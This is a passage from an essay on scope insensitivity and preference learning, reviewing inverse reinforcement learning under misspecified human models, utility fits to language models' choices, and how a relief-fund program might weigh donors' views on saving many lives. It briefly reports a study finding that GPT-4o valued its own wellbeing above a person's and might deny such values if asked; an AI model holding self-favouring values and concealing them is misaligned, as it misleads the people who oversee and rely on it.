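| Their biases are unknown, but they are close to optimal | 86% |
| Their biases are unknown, with no starting assumption that they are close to optimal | 3% |

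The last row shows that the program learned almost nothing useful without an assumption linking behaviour to values, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect. Learning the biases also reduced the reward, because the neural network that modelled people's planning was imprecise. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact model obtained 98 per cent of the reward and the learned models about 87 per cent.

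Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated scope insensitivity by replacing each positive reward r with ln(1 + r), and did the same for losses with an adjustable weight to represent loss aversion. Contrary to their expectations, most types of bias could make people's values easier to infer if the program had the right model. For example, a short-sighted driver may overtake or merge depending on how much they care about speed, while a driver who plans further ahead merges either way. The logarithmic bias was the only type that never helped, probably because it squeezes large rewards together, so people with different values behave more alike.

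Using the wrong model was much worse. When a program treated biased people as merely noisy, its inferences could be less accurate than its initial guesses. Modeling roughly the right type of bias was often enough to do much better, even if the program's estimate of the bias's strength was wrong. This is encouraging for a learner built to account for people compressing large numbers, but not for one that has to infer whether they do.

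Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough. In the worst case it is not. They proved that tiny errors placed at exactly the wrong actions can make the inferred reward wildly inaccurate. Under a smoothness condition that rules out such contrived cases, they found a much better guarantee:

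expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The constant c describes how sharply the data favour some rewards over others. Ten people also gave demonstrations by playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. Better models of the players led to better estimates of where they were trying to land.

The guarantee is least useful when the question is whether there is a ceiling. For a Bradley–Terry difference of 10, c can be at most about 0.000045, so the multiplier 2/c is at least 44,000. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the true model of a person would determine a single best reward function, but in the bird example several combinations of values and errors fit equally well.

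Confusing these combinations would matter in practice. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all courses of action identically only if they differ in a few harmless ways, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Changing the reward for saving n birds from n to n/(n + 100) is not one of these ways, so it alters some rankings. If a program must choose between saving 2,000 birds for certain and an even chance of saving 200,000 or none, it takes the gamble if it values every bird equally, but saves the 2,000 if it uses the saturating function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that nobody will ever realistically have a fully correct model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

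### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Recent work extends the problem to people's beliefs and to changes in their behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can predict without knowing how an agent thinks the world works. In the bird example, a low bid could reflect doubts about the netting, a lack of concern, or both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people's behaviour stays the same over time. That assumption would fail if people got better at judging large numbers with practice.

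Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, addresses the confusion between concern and perception most directly. A comparison can be hard because the two options are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that people don't notice. Xing's model separates these cases:

log-odds of choosing A = d + a × (true value of A − true value of B).

Here a is how much attention people give to the difference, and d is any tendency to choose A regardless of its value. If d is zero, 55 per cent of people choose the better option when the true difference is 4 and a is 0.05, and also when the true difference is 0.2 and a is 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives an estimated difference of 0.2 in both cases.

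If attention is the same for every comparison, the inferred values are all too large or too small by the same factor, which cannot create a ceiling. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds the same effect when a program misjudges how random a person's choices are. But attention may fall as numbers grow. Suppose each doubling of the number of birds adds one unit of true value, and people notice each step half as well as the one before. A Bradley–Terry learner trained only on comparisons between neighbouring numbers in this series infers gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. These gains never add up to more than 2, so the learner infers a ceiling that does not exist.

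Comparisons between more distant numbers could expose the error. In this example, the first three doublings appear to add 1.75 units in total, but if people pay full attention when they compare the first number directly with one eight times as large, the difference appears to be 3. No single set of scores fits both results. Xing shows that such inconsistencies can reverse a ranking. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. Most people prefer A to each of the others, but if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

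Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in preferences between pairs, while chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. The excess is statistically significant but small. It may have nothing to do with attention, because combining votes from people with different tastes, on different questions, can produce the same pattern.

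Consistent answers would not prove that people paid equal attention. Xing shows that, for any set of values, some combination of attention and default tendencies fits the observed choices exactly, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not change this. Response times and eye movements may help because they can provide information about how people decided. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to tell which of two options is better, and at zero attention no number is enough. Making the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds easier to see may therefore help more than collecting thousands more bids.

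## Do language models trained on human data show the same curve?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, a stage called post-training, to produce a chat model. Either stage could lead a model to treat the thousandth life or pound as worth less than the first. Researchers have looked for this curve much as they do in people, by asking models for choices and ratings.

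### From forced choices to a logarithm

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The models, which are now old, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and versions of Llama and Qwen.

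The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

To see how models value quantities, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X could be lives in a particular country or a person's wellbeing. They found that a logarithm often fitted the utilities very well:

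U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

If the variance is the same at every quantity, this curve implies that a model picks 2,000 lives over 1,000 exactly as consistently as it picks 20 over 10. As with the Bradley–Terry model, the scale measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and reading it as how much better one outcome is requires a further assumption. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence for that assumption, because the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes in more capable models. But one of their example lotteries, with even odds of $100 or nothing, provides little evidence about how models value millions of lives.

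The close fit doesn't show that utility has no ceiling, either. The researchers dropped a good from the analysis if its mean squared error around the logarithm exceeded 0.05. Suppose a model's true utility for N lives is proportional to 1 − N^(−0.2), which reaches three quarters of its ceiling at 1,000 lives. If utility rises by 2 units between 1 and 1,000 lives, and the questions use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives, the best-fitting logarithm has a mean squared error of about 0.02, so this bounded curve would easily pass the test.

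### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Exchange rates between goods follow from the fitted curves. To find how many units M of good B are worth N units of good A, set the two utilities equal and solve:

M = e^((b_A − b_B)/a_B) × N^(a_A/a_B).

If both curves have the same slope a, the rate is e^((b_A − b_B)/a) at every quantity. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many units are at stake, so a single figure is incomplete.

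With this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They call these values troubling and say the model may deny them if asked directly.

I would be cautious about the size of these rates, because the slope is in the denominator of the exponent. With a made-up slope of 0.3 and variances of 1, a rate of ten to one needs a utility gap of only 0.69 between equal numbers of lives, which means choosing the Japanese lives 69 per cent of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the same gap would give a rate of about three to one. A model that responds weakly to numbers will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates even if its favouritism is mild. Favouritism would still be a problem, but the ten-to-one rate partly measures scope insensitivity.

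The models' indecision is similarly ambiguous. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. The averaged data fit a utility function much better, but a model that failed to register the difference between two numbers could produce the same split.

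### How would it feel to win £12?

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) reported a much flatter curve for money. In June 2026, the researchers asked nine post-trained models how they would feel if they won or lost sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. The researchers don't treat the answers as evidence that models feel anything.

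Marks and Vollberg fitted power functions, in which the rating is proportional to the sum of money raised to an exponent ρ. When each question came in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. They call this more extreme than the usual human estimate of 0.88, but that estimate comes from people's choices between gambles, not from ratings.

The human experiment that they copied is a fairer comparison. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, had 56 volunteers rate their feelings about winning and losing the same range of sums, with real money at stake. The average exponent was 0.512 for expected feelings and 0.425 for feelings reported afterwards. The models' ratings are still flatter, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 0.37 and 0.88.

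The prompt format affected the results more than the choice of model did. The researchers ran GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions: either each prompt included the model's earlier ratings, or a single prompt listed every sum.

| Source of the curve | Exponent for gains | £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 0.88 | 37 times |
| People's expected feelings | 0.512 | 8 times |
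| Kimi K2.5, one sum per prompt | 0.20 | 2.3 times |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings visible | 0.56 | 10 times |
| Kimi K2.5, all sums together | 0.96 | 51 times |
| GPT-5 nano, one sum per prompt | 0.16 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings visible | 0.34 | 4 times |
| GPT-5 nano, all sums together | 0.98 | 55 times |

People also respond more to quantity when they see several amounts together. But the nearly straight lines in the joint condition may not reflect careful comparison, because in 25 of its 30 runs GPT-5 nano just gave the rounded amount as its rating, such as 12 for winning £12.

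Kimi K2.5's curve for isolated sums would reach 50, the top of the rating scale, at around £150. A power function keeps rising past that point, so it can't describe the model's ratings of much larger sums. Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider or unlimited scale, and they acknowledge that a finite one can compress the ratings of large amounts. They point out that this would not explain why eight of the nine models generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses. People in the earlier experiment rated the two about equally.

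### Choices over the same sums

The models also chose between even-odds gambles and certain amounts. If Kimi K2.5 had followed its isolated ratings, it would have chosen an even chance of a prize over a certain sum only when the prize was more than 2^(1/0.20) = 32 times as large. For example, it would have taken a certain 40p over an even chance of £12.

Most of the models tested did not show the human curve. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 94 to 100 per cent of the gambles with a higher average payout than the alternative, and at most 10 per cent of those with a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the average less closely. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the unfavourable gambles, and Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles of either kind. When the averages were equal, every model except GPT-4o mini usually took the certain option,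 which suggests mild caution.

The exponents that Marks and Vollberg fitted to choices range from about 0.22 to 0.97, which seems to contradict this. But those estimates come from gambles that set a gain G against a loss L, with £0 as the alternative. If α is the exponent and λ the extra weight on losses, a model should accept when

G^α > λ·L^α.

When λ is 1, this condition reduces to G > L whatever α is. Gemini 3 Flash has an α of about 0.34 and a λ of 1.04, so it needs a gain only 12 to 14 per cent larger than the loss. A low α here mostly reflects how the consistency of the choices changes with the stakes, so it is a poor measure of how fast the value of extra money falls.

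Choosing the option with the highest average payout isn't evidence of unbounded utility either, because bounded and unbounded utility functions over total wealth lead to almost the same choices when the sums are this small.

### Do the preferences carry over?

A utility curve is more informative if it predicts something besides answers to similar questions. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether fitted utilities do this for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fit.

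They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome. Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the outcome made no detectable difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a prompt with no promised outcome.

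The models could do better, since work they wrote after an explicit appeal for effort won 77 per cent of the time. Quality fell when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so the models also responded to some consequences.

This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives for writing well, but weaker evidence that they predict nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A model might also allocate money according to its fitted utilities and still translate equally well for every cause. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time.

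Fitted preferences also shift with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made choices between 50 outcomes with no stated task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the ratio of two outcomes' utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another for the median pair, and 1.89 times as large for money against human life.

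These are ratios of utilities, so we can't compare them directly with Mazeika's ten lives for one, which is a ratio of quantities. On a shallow logarithmic curve, a modest change in utility corresponds to a much larger change in the number of lives. Earlier checks found that GPT-4o's utilities were stable across seven languages and various rewordings, but those checks didn't change the task. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the plain question is one context among many, and it was often an unusual one.

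A smooth curve can also hide reversals. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (June 2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passes if each version wins at least as often as any worse one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano passed in 25 to 54 per cent of cases without step-by-step reasoning, and in 58 to 74 per cent with it. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. It also leaves out outcomes that can vary only in quantity, so it would be worth repeating with numbers of lives.

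### Text, training or the question?

The strongest evidence suggests that the curve depends on the question format. GPT-5 nano's exponent rose from 0.16 to 0.98 when the format changed but the model and the sums stayed the same, so neither figure can be a fixed fact about how it values money. The format doesn't explain why isolated ratings flatten, though. To explain that, we need to compare models at different stages of training.

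In a comparison by Marks and Vollberg, the base model Llama 3.1 405B, which had no post-training, gave ratings with an exponent of about 0.07 and also rated gains above losses. This suggests that a model can learn a flat curve from text alone. They speculate that the tilt towards gains comes from the prevalence of positive words in human language. They treat the result as preliminary because the base model answered in February 2026, with different wording that left out the odds of winning.

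Mazeika and colleagues also suspect the training text, because the utilities of larger models are similar and these models learn from overlapping data. Trhlik and colleagues reason similarly from the fact that context affects models from three countries. Neither argument can distinguish the effect of the text from that of post-training, because all of Trhlik's models and those on Mazeika's main list had been through both stages, and different companies' post-training may be as similar as their data.

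Later training can change the choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. They did not measure whether its curve for quantities became steeper or flatter. Researchers could test how human raters affect the curve by training copies of one base model on different people's judgements, or on the same judgements with different methods, and then asking each copy about the same numbers of lives.

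A simpler test would ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Marks and Vollberg could not rerun their base model with the corrected wording because the provider had withdrawn the model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, using a Thurstonian fit to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts. The same method could show at which stage of training the curve appears if it were applied to quantities of money and lives.

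## What should a preference learner conclude about what people want?

Even if researchers agreed on exactly how people choose, they could still disagree about which choices reflect what people want, because they cannot tell values from errors by behaviour alone. The designers of a preference learner therefore have to decide how to treat people's insensitivity to numbers. They could have the program correct it as a mistake, accept it as part of what people value, or ask people what they want. They might also conclude that people have no settled preference until someone asks, in which case the program would have no existing preference to learn.

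### One decision, three curves

Suppose a program runs a relief fund for a donor. It can either save 10,000 people for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of saving 10 million and otherwise save nobody. The table shows what it would do if it maximised expected value under each of three utility curves it might have inferred from the donor's behaviour.

| Inferred value of saving n people | 10,000 for certain | 1% chance of 10 million | Choice | Chance at which it would gamble |
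|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10,000 | 100,000 | gamble | above 0.1% |
| ln(1 + n) | 9.2 | 0.16 | certainty | above 57% |
| n up to 10,000, then nothing more | 10,000 | 100 | certainty | never |

If the donor values every life equally, choosing certainty gives up 90,000 lives on average, nine tenths of the available value. If the logarithmic curve is right, gambling gives up 98 per cent of the value, and if the cap is right, 99 per cent. A program that gambles wrongly will usually let 10,000 people die whom it could have saved. Wrongly choosing certainty may go unnoticed, because it always saves 10,000 people.

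The logarithmic and capped programs make the same choice here, but if the chance of saving 10 million were 60 per cent, the logarithmic program would gamble and the capped one still would not. If every life counts equally, refusing the gamble saves 5.99 million fewer lives on average. If the logarithm is right, refusing loses only 5 per cent of the value, and if the cap is right, gambling loses 40 per cent.

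Knowing whether the donor's utility has a cap would not settle the original choice. If the cap is 1 million lives, the two options are equally good, and with any higher cap the gamble is better. Without a cap, the choice depends on how quickly value rises with n. If value rises as a power of n, the program should gamble only if the exponent is above 2/3. When US officials valued public programmes with the help of side-by-side comparisons, their valuations had an exponent of about 0.53, which would favour certainty if it applied to lives.

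### Counting every life

In *Scope Insensitivity*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats it as an error that people bid about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. On his account, people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, whatever the number of birds, and their feelings about that picture largely determine what they pay. He advises thinking about the numbers instead.

*Feeling Moral*, on the site Read the Sequences, reports that most people would rather save 400 lives for certain than take a 90 per cent chance of saving 500. But when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths, most people gamble. Because the outcomes are the same, no utility curve over the number of survivors, bounded or not, can explain a clear preference for certainty in one version and for the gamble in the other.

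This shows that wording affects people's choices, but it doesn't show which choice is the mistake. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but that makes it better only if each life adds the same value, which Yudkowsky asserts without argument. Someone who saw both versions and settled on saving the 400 would be just as consistent as someone who settled on the gamble.

A better argument for counting lives equally comes from another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Whoever saves a single life*. A man has just saved a child from a train when he sees a second child on the tracks. It would be absurd for him to say that he had already done an unimaginably good deed and so had no reason to act again. If the next person always matters as much as the first, value rises linearly with the number of lives saved. Side-by-side comparisons, by contrast, mainly show that people prefer saving more lives to saving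 fewer, which would also be true if value rose logarithmically.

Even a donor who counts every life equally might refuse to gamble with lives. *Expected Utility Maximization*, on the website utilitarianism.net, compares saving one patient for certain with a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, and recommends the gamble because it saves ten people on average. The relief fund faces the same odds on a larger scale. But the average is the right guide only for someone neutral about risk.

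The forum post *On expected utility, part 2* tries to persuade cautious people in steps. Suppose someone would give up saving one person for a coin toss that saves five on heads, and saving five for a toss that saves 15 on heads. They should then give up saving one person for two tosses that save 15 only if both land heads, because they would accept each toss in turn.

The relief fund's gamble can be broken into steps in the same way. A donor who would always accept a 21.5 per cent chance of saving ten times as many people could go from 10,000 to 100,000, then to 1 million, then to 10 million, with about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at all three steps. A donor with logarithmic value would refuse the first step, because they would need a chance above 80 per cent to accept it. A donor who saw no added value in saving more than 1 million people would accept the first two steps and refuse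 the third. The argument therefore works only on people who would accept every step, and a program can't infer that someone would do so from their choices about small groups.

### Keeping a limit

Defenders of diminishing concern can point out that each person in the bird study saw only one number of birds, so nobody gave inconsistent answers. Critics who call the bids an error must assume some standard for how fast the bids should have risen with the number of birds.

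A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity* adds that people have limited budgets and may pay only a fair share. The commenter imagines paying $100 to save ten swans but only $50 towards saving 2 million, reasoning that $50 each from one person in ten would be enough.

As with the birds, this explains why people's payments stay flat as the number saved rises, but not why the value they place on saving more would. If the relief fund could save either 2,000 or 200,000 swans for the same price, neither a tight budget nor a wish to pay only a fair share would be a reason to save fewer.

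Partiality doesn't support a flat curve either. Many philosophers think it is permissible to care more about your family and your own projects than about strangers. But a parent could value their child as much as 1,000 strangers and still value every stranger equally. Partiality lowers the curve for strangers without bending it.

If the donor's utility curve really does bend, the value of a rescue depends on how many people others have already saved. Suppose the donor values the total number of people saved this year, n, at ln(1 + n), and learns that other charities have already saved a million. Saving another 10,000 now adds only about 0.01, around 1/900 of what it would have added if those charities had saved no one. The 1 per cent chance of saving 10 million adds 0.024 in expectation, so the donor should switch to the gamble. Few people would think that other charities' work makes a rescue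 matter 900 times less, or that it is a reason to start gambling with lives.

The defender can reply that the limit applies to how much good the donor wants to do, not to how much the survivors' lives matter. A donor can coherently want to do a decent amount of good and then turn to other things, and many people would endorse this after careful thought. It also fits the wilderness experiment, in which people kept paying to protect more areas. But a limit on the donor's effort gives a program that already has the money no reason to save fewer people with it.

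The refusal to gamble is easier to defend than the flat bids. A donor can understand how large 10 million is, think each life equally important, and still be unwilling to let 10,000 people die for a 1 per cent chance of saving 10 million. A preference learner that treated this caution as a failure to grasp large numbers would be correcting a preference the donor might stand by.

### Asking the donor

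A program that is unsure which curve is right could average over them, but the result depends on how it compares their scales. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that every life counts equally or that value stops rising at 10,000 lives. If it treats the first life saved as worth the same on both curves, it should gamble whenever it gives the straight line a probability above 10 per cent. If it treats saving all 10 million as worth the same on both, it should gamble only when that probability is above 99 per cent. The donor's behaviour doesn't show which comparison is right.

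This is a reason for a preference learner to ask people what they want. In an assistance game, a program and a person share a goal, but the program starts out uncertain what that goal is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with training a model to produce single answers that people rate highly, which discourages the model from asking clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the program ask a question only when the benefit of better help outweighs the user's time and effort in reading and answering it.

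Asking a question is clearly worthwhile here. If the program assigns equal probability to the two curves and gives the first life the same value on both, gambling has an expected value of 50,050. Learning the right curve first would raise this to 55,000, a gain equivalent to saving 4,950 people.

But the donor's answer could be mistaken too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore has the program model both a person's tastes and the limits of their rationality. To use such a model, designers still need a way to decide which answers deserve more weight.

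*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers economists a rule for ranking options by a person's choices. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is also available. If the person's choices between them conflict because of something irrelevant to the outcome, such as wording or timing, the rule leaves A and B unranked.

It also allows economists to discard choices people make when they misperceive their options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, if a simple test showed that the donor had read 10 million as 10,000, the program could disregard that choice.

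Bernheim and Rangel also point out that the conditions in which people choose best may be rare. Choices about isolated appeals are therefore not a better guide just because donors usually see one appeal at a time. If people process simple choices more accurately, a preference learner should give more weight to a choice between two rescues than to a dollar figure that someone has to invent.

The program could ask the donor which of two conflicting answers should count, but Bernheim and Rangel note that the reply would be just one more choice. The earlier choices cannot justify giving it priority, and asking the donor whether it should have priority would only produce another choice with the same problem. Designers who rely on reflection must therefore defend it on other grounds. One is that people who have understood the numbers and compared the cases are less likely to be mistaken about them.

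Asking works less well if the conversation changes what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change over time, but only in a sequence that the program does not influence. It proves fundamental limits on learning to help someone whose preferences adapt during the interaction.

Better questions may still help. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot focus its questions on the task features it was unsure about, and explain to users what to pay attention to. Each change made its inferences about what users wanted more accurate, and the two worked best together. That research had a right answer to recover, but an explanation that draws the donor's attention to the number of lives might either reveal a concern they already had or create a new one.

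### Answers built by the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often have no ready-made preference to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he describes a choice between two road-safety programmes. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people picked the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have picked that programme. A preference learner would infer that most people put lives first or that hardly anyone does, depending on whether it was trained on the choices or on the filled-in figures.

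People do the same with their own money. Gamblers at a Las Vegas casino compared two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, but they lost 24 otherwise. The riskier bet gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, but they lost 5 otherwise. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent asked a higher price for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, draws on many studies of this kind.

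People may still have some stable preferences. Hardly anyone would rather save fewer people when everything else is equal, however the question is worded. Slovic also reports that preference reversals between gambles disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have had real preferences that the early questions measured badly, or they may equally have learned to construct consistent answers to avoid the penalties. Either way, donors get no market feedback on what a stranger's life is worth.

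If people construct their preferences when asked, the way a program asks affects their answers. Slovic quotes earlier work that compares survey designers to architects who help build values, rather than archaeologists who uncover them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this idea to AI systems that interact with people for years. They want designers to ensure that the resulting changes in people's values are free of manipulation and that people would accept them on reflection.

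Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences come from deeper values and reasons, which people weigh differently in different contexts and sometimes cannot weigh at all. They see some merit in aiming for what people would want if they were better informed. But if someone's values change without their learning anything new, neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. On their view, a good assistant admits that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision, and does not pretend to know which option is best.

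For the relief fund, this would mean showing the donor the decision in more than one form. If 10 million people are at risk, the decision can also be described as a choice between 9.99 million certain deaths and a 1 per cent chance that nobody dies. Someone who prefers certainty in the first version may well gamble in this one, in which case their answer would depend on which version the program used.

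In an emergency there may be no time for such a conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. A public health agency could commit in advance to counting every life equally and to either accepting or refusing long odds. Its program could then act without estimating anyone's utility curve. Agreed standards are a better basis for public decisions than survey bids, but people would still have to settle their disagreement about long odds when they negotiate the standard.

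### One's own money and other people's lives

Few people would want a program to correct their tendency to value each additional dollar of their own less. They can easily explain this tendency, since their first dollars pay for food and rent and later ones pay for things they need less. That explanation does not apply to lives, because the hundredth person in a flood needs rescuing as much as the first did.

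A program therefore needs different evidence about money and lives. For money, it can start by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, then estimate how fast the value falls, especially from choices over large sums. For lives, it first has to find out whether people's responses still barely change with the number of lives when they understand the numbers, compare the options and know that the price is the same. It also needs to measure attitudes to risk separately, because a donor may value every life equally and still refuse a small chance of saving many.

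Studies of reflection only partly support this contrast. The side-by-side comparisons of treatments and the experiments on adding people to the world suggest that people give more weight to numbers when they compare cases or reflect. But even with this help, the officials' valuations rose less than proportionally, so this evidence favours a steeper curve rather than a straight line.

For money, the evidence comes mostly from considered answers, such as those Kimball and colleagues collected about richer and poorer families, rather than from tests of whether people stick to those answers. Reflection may weaken some kinds of caution, such as refusing a favourable $100 bet, without changing people's view that a millionaire needs another $100 less than a poor family does. This evidence doesn't show that people would endorse a ceiling on the utility of money.

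Researchers could test this directly by showing people their own conflicting answers, explaining what each implies and asking which they want to change. They could do this with the same people for their own money and for strangers' lives, then repeat it weeks later with the questions in a different order. If, regardless of question order, people still valued each extra dollar less than the last but revised answers that had barely changed with the number of lives, there would be good reason to program a preference learner to treat money and lives differently.
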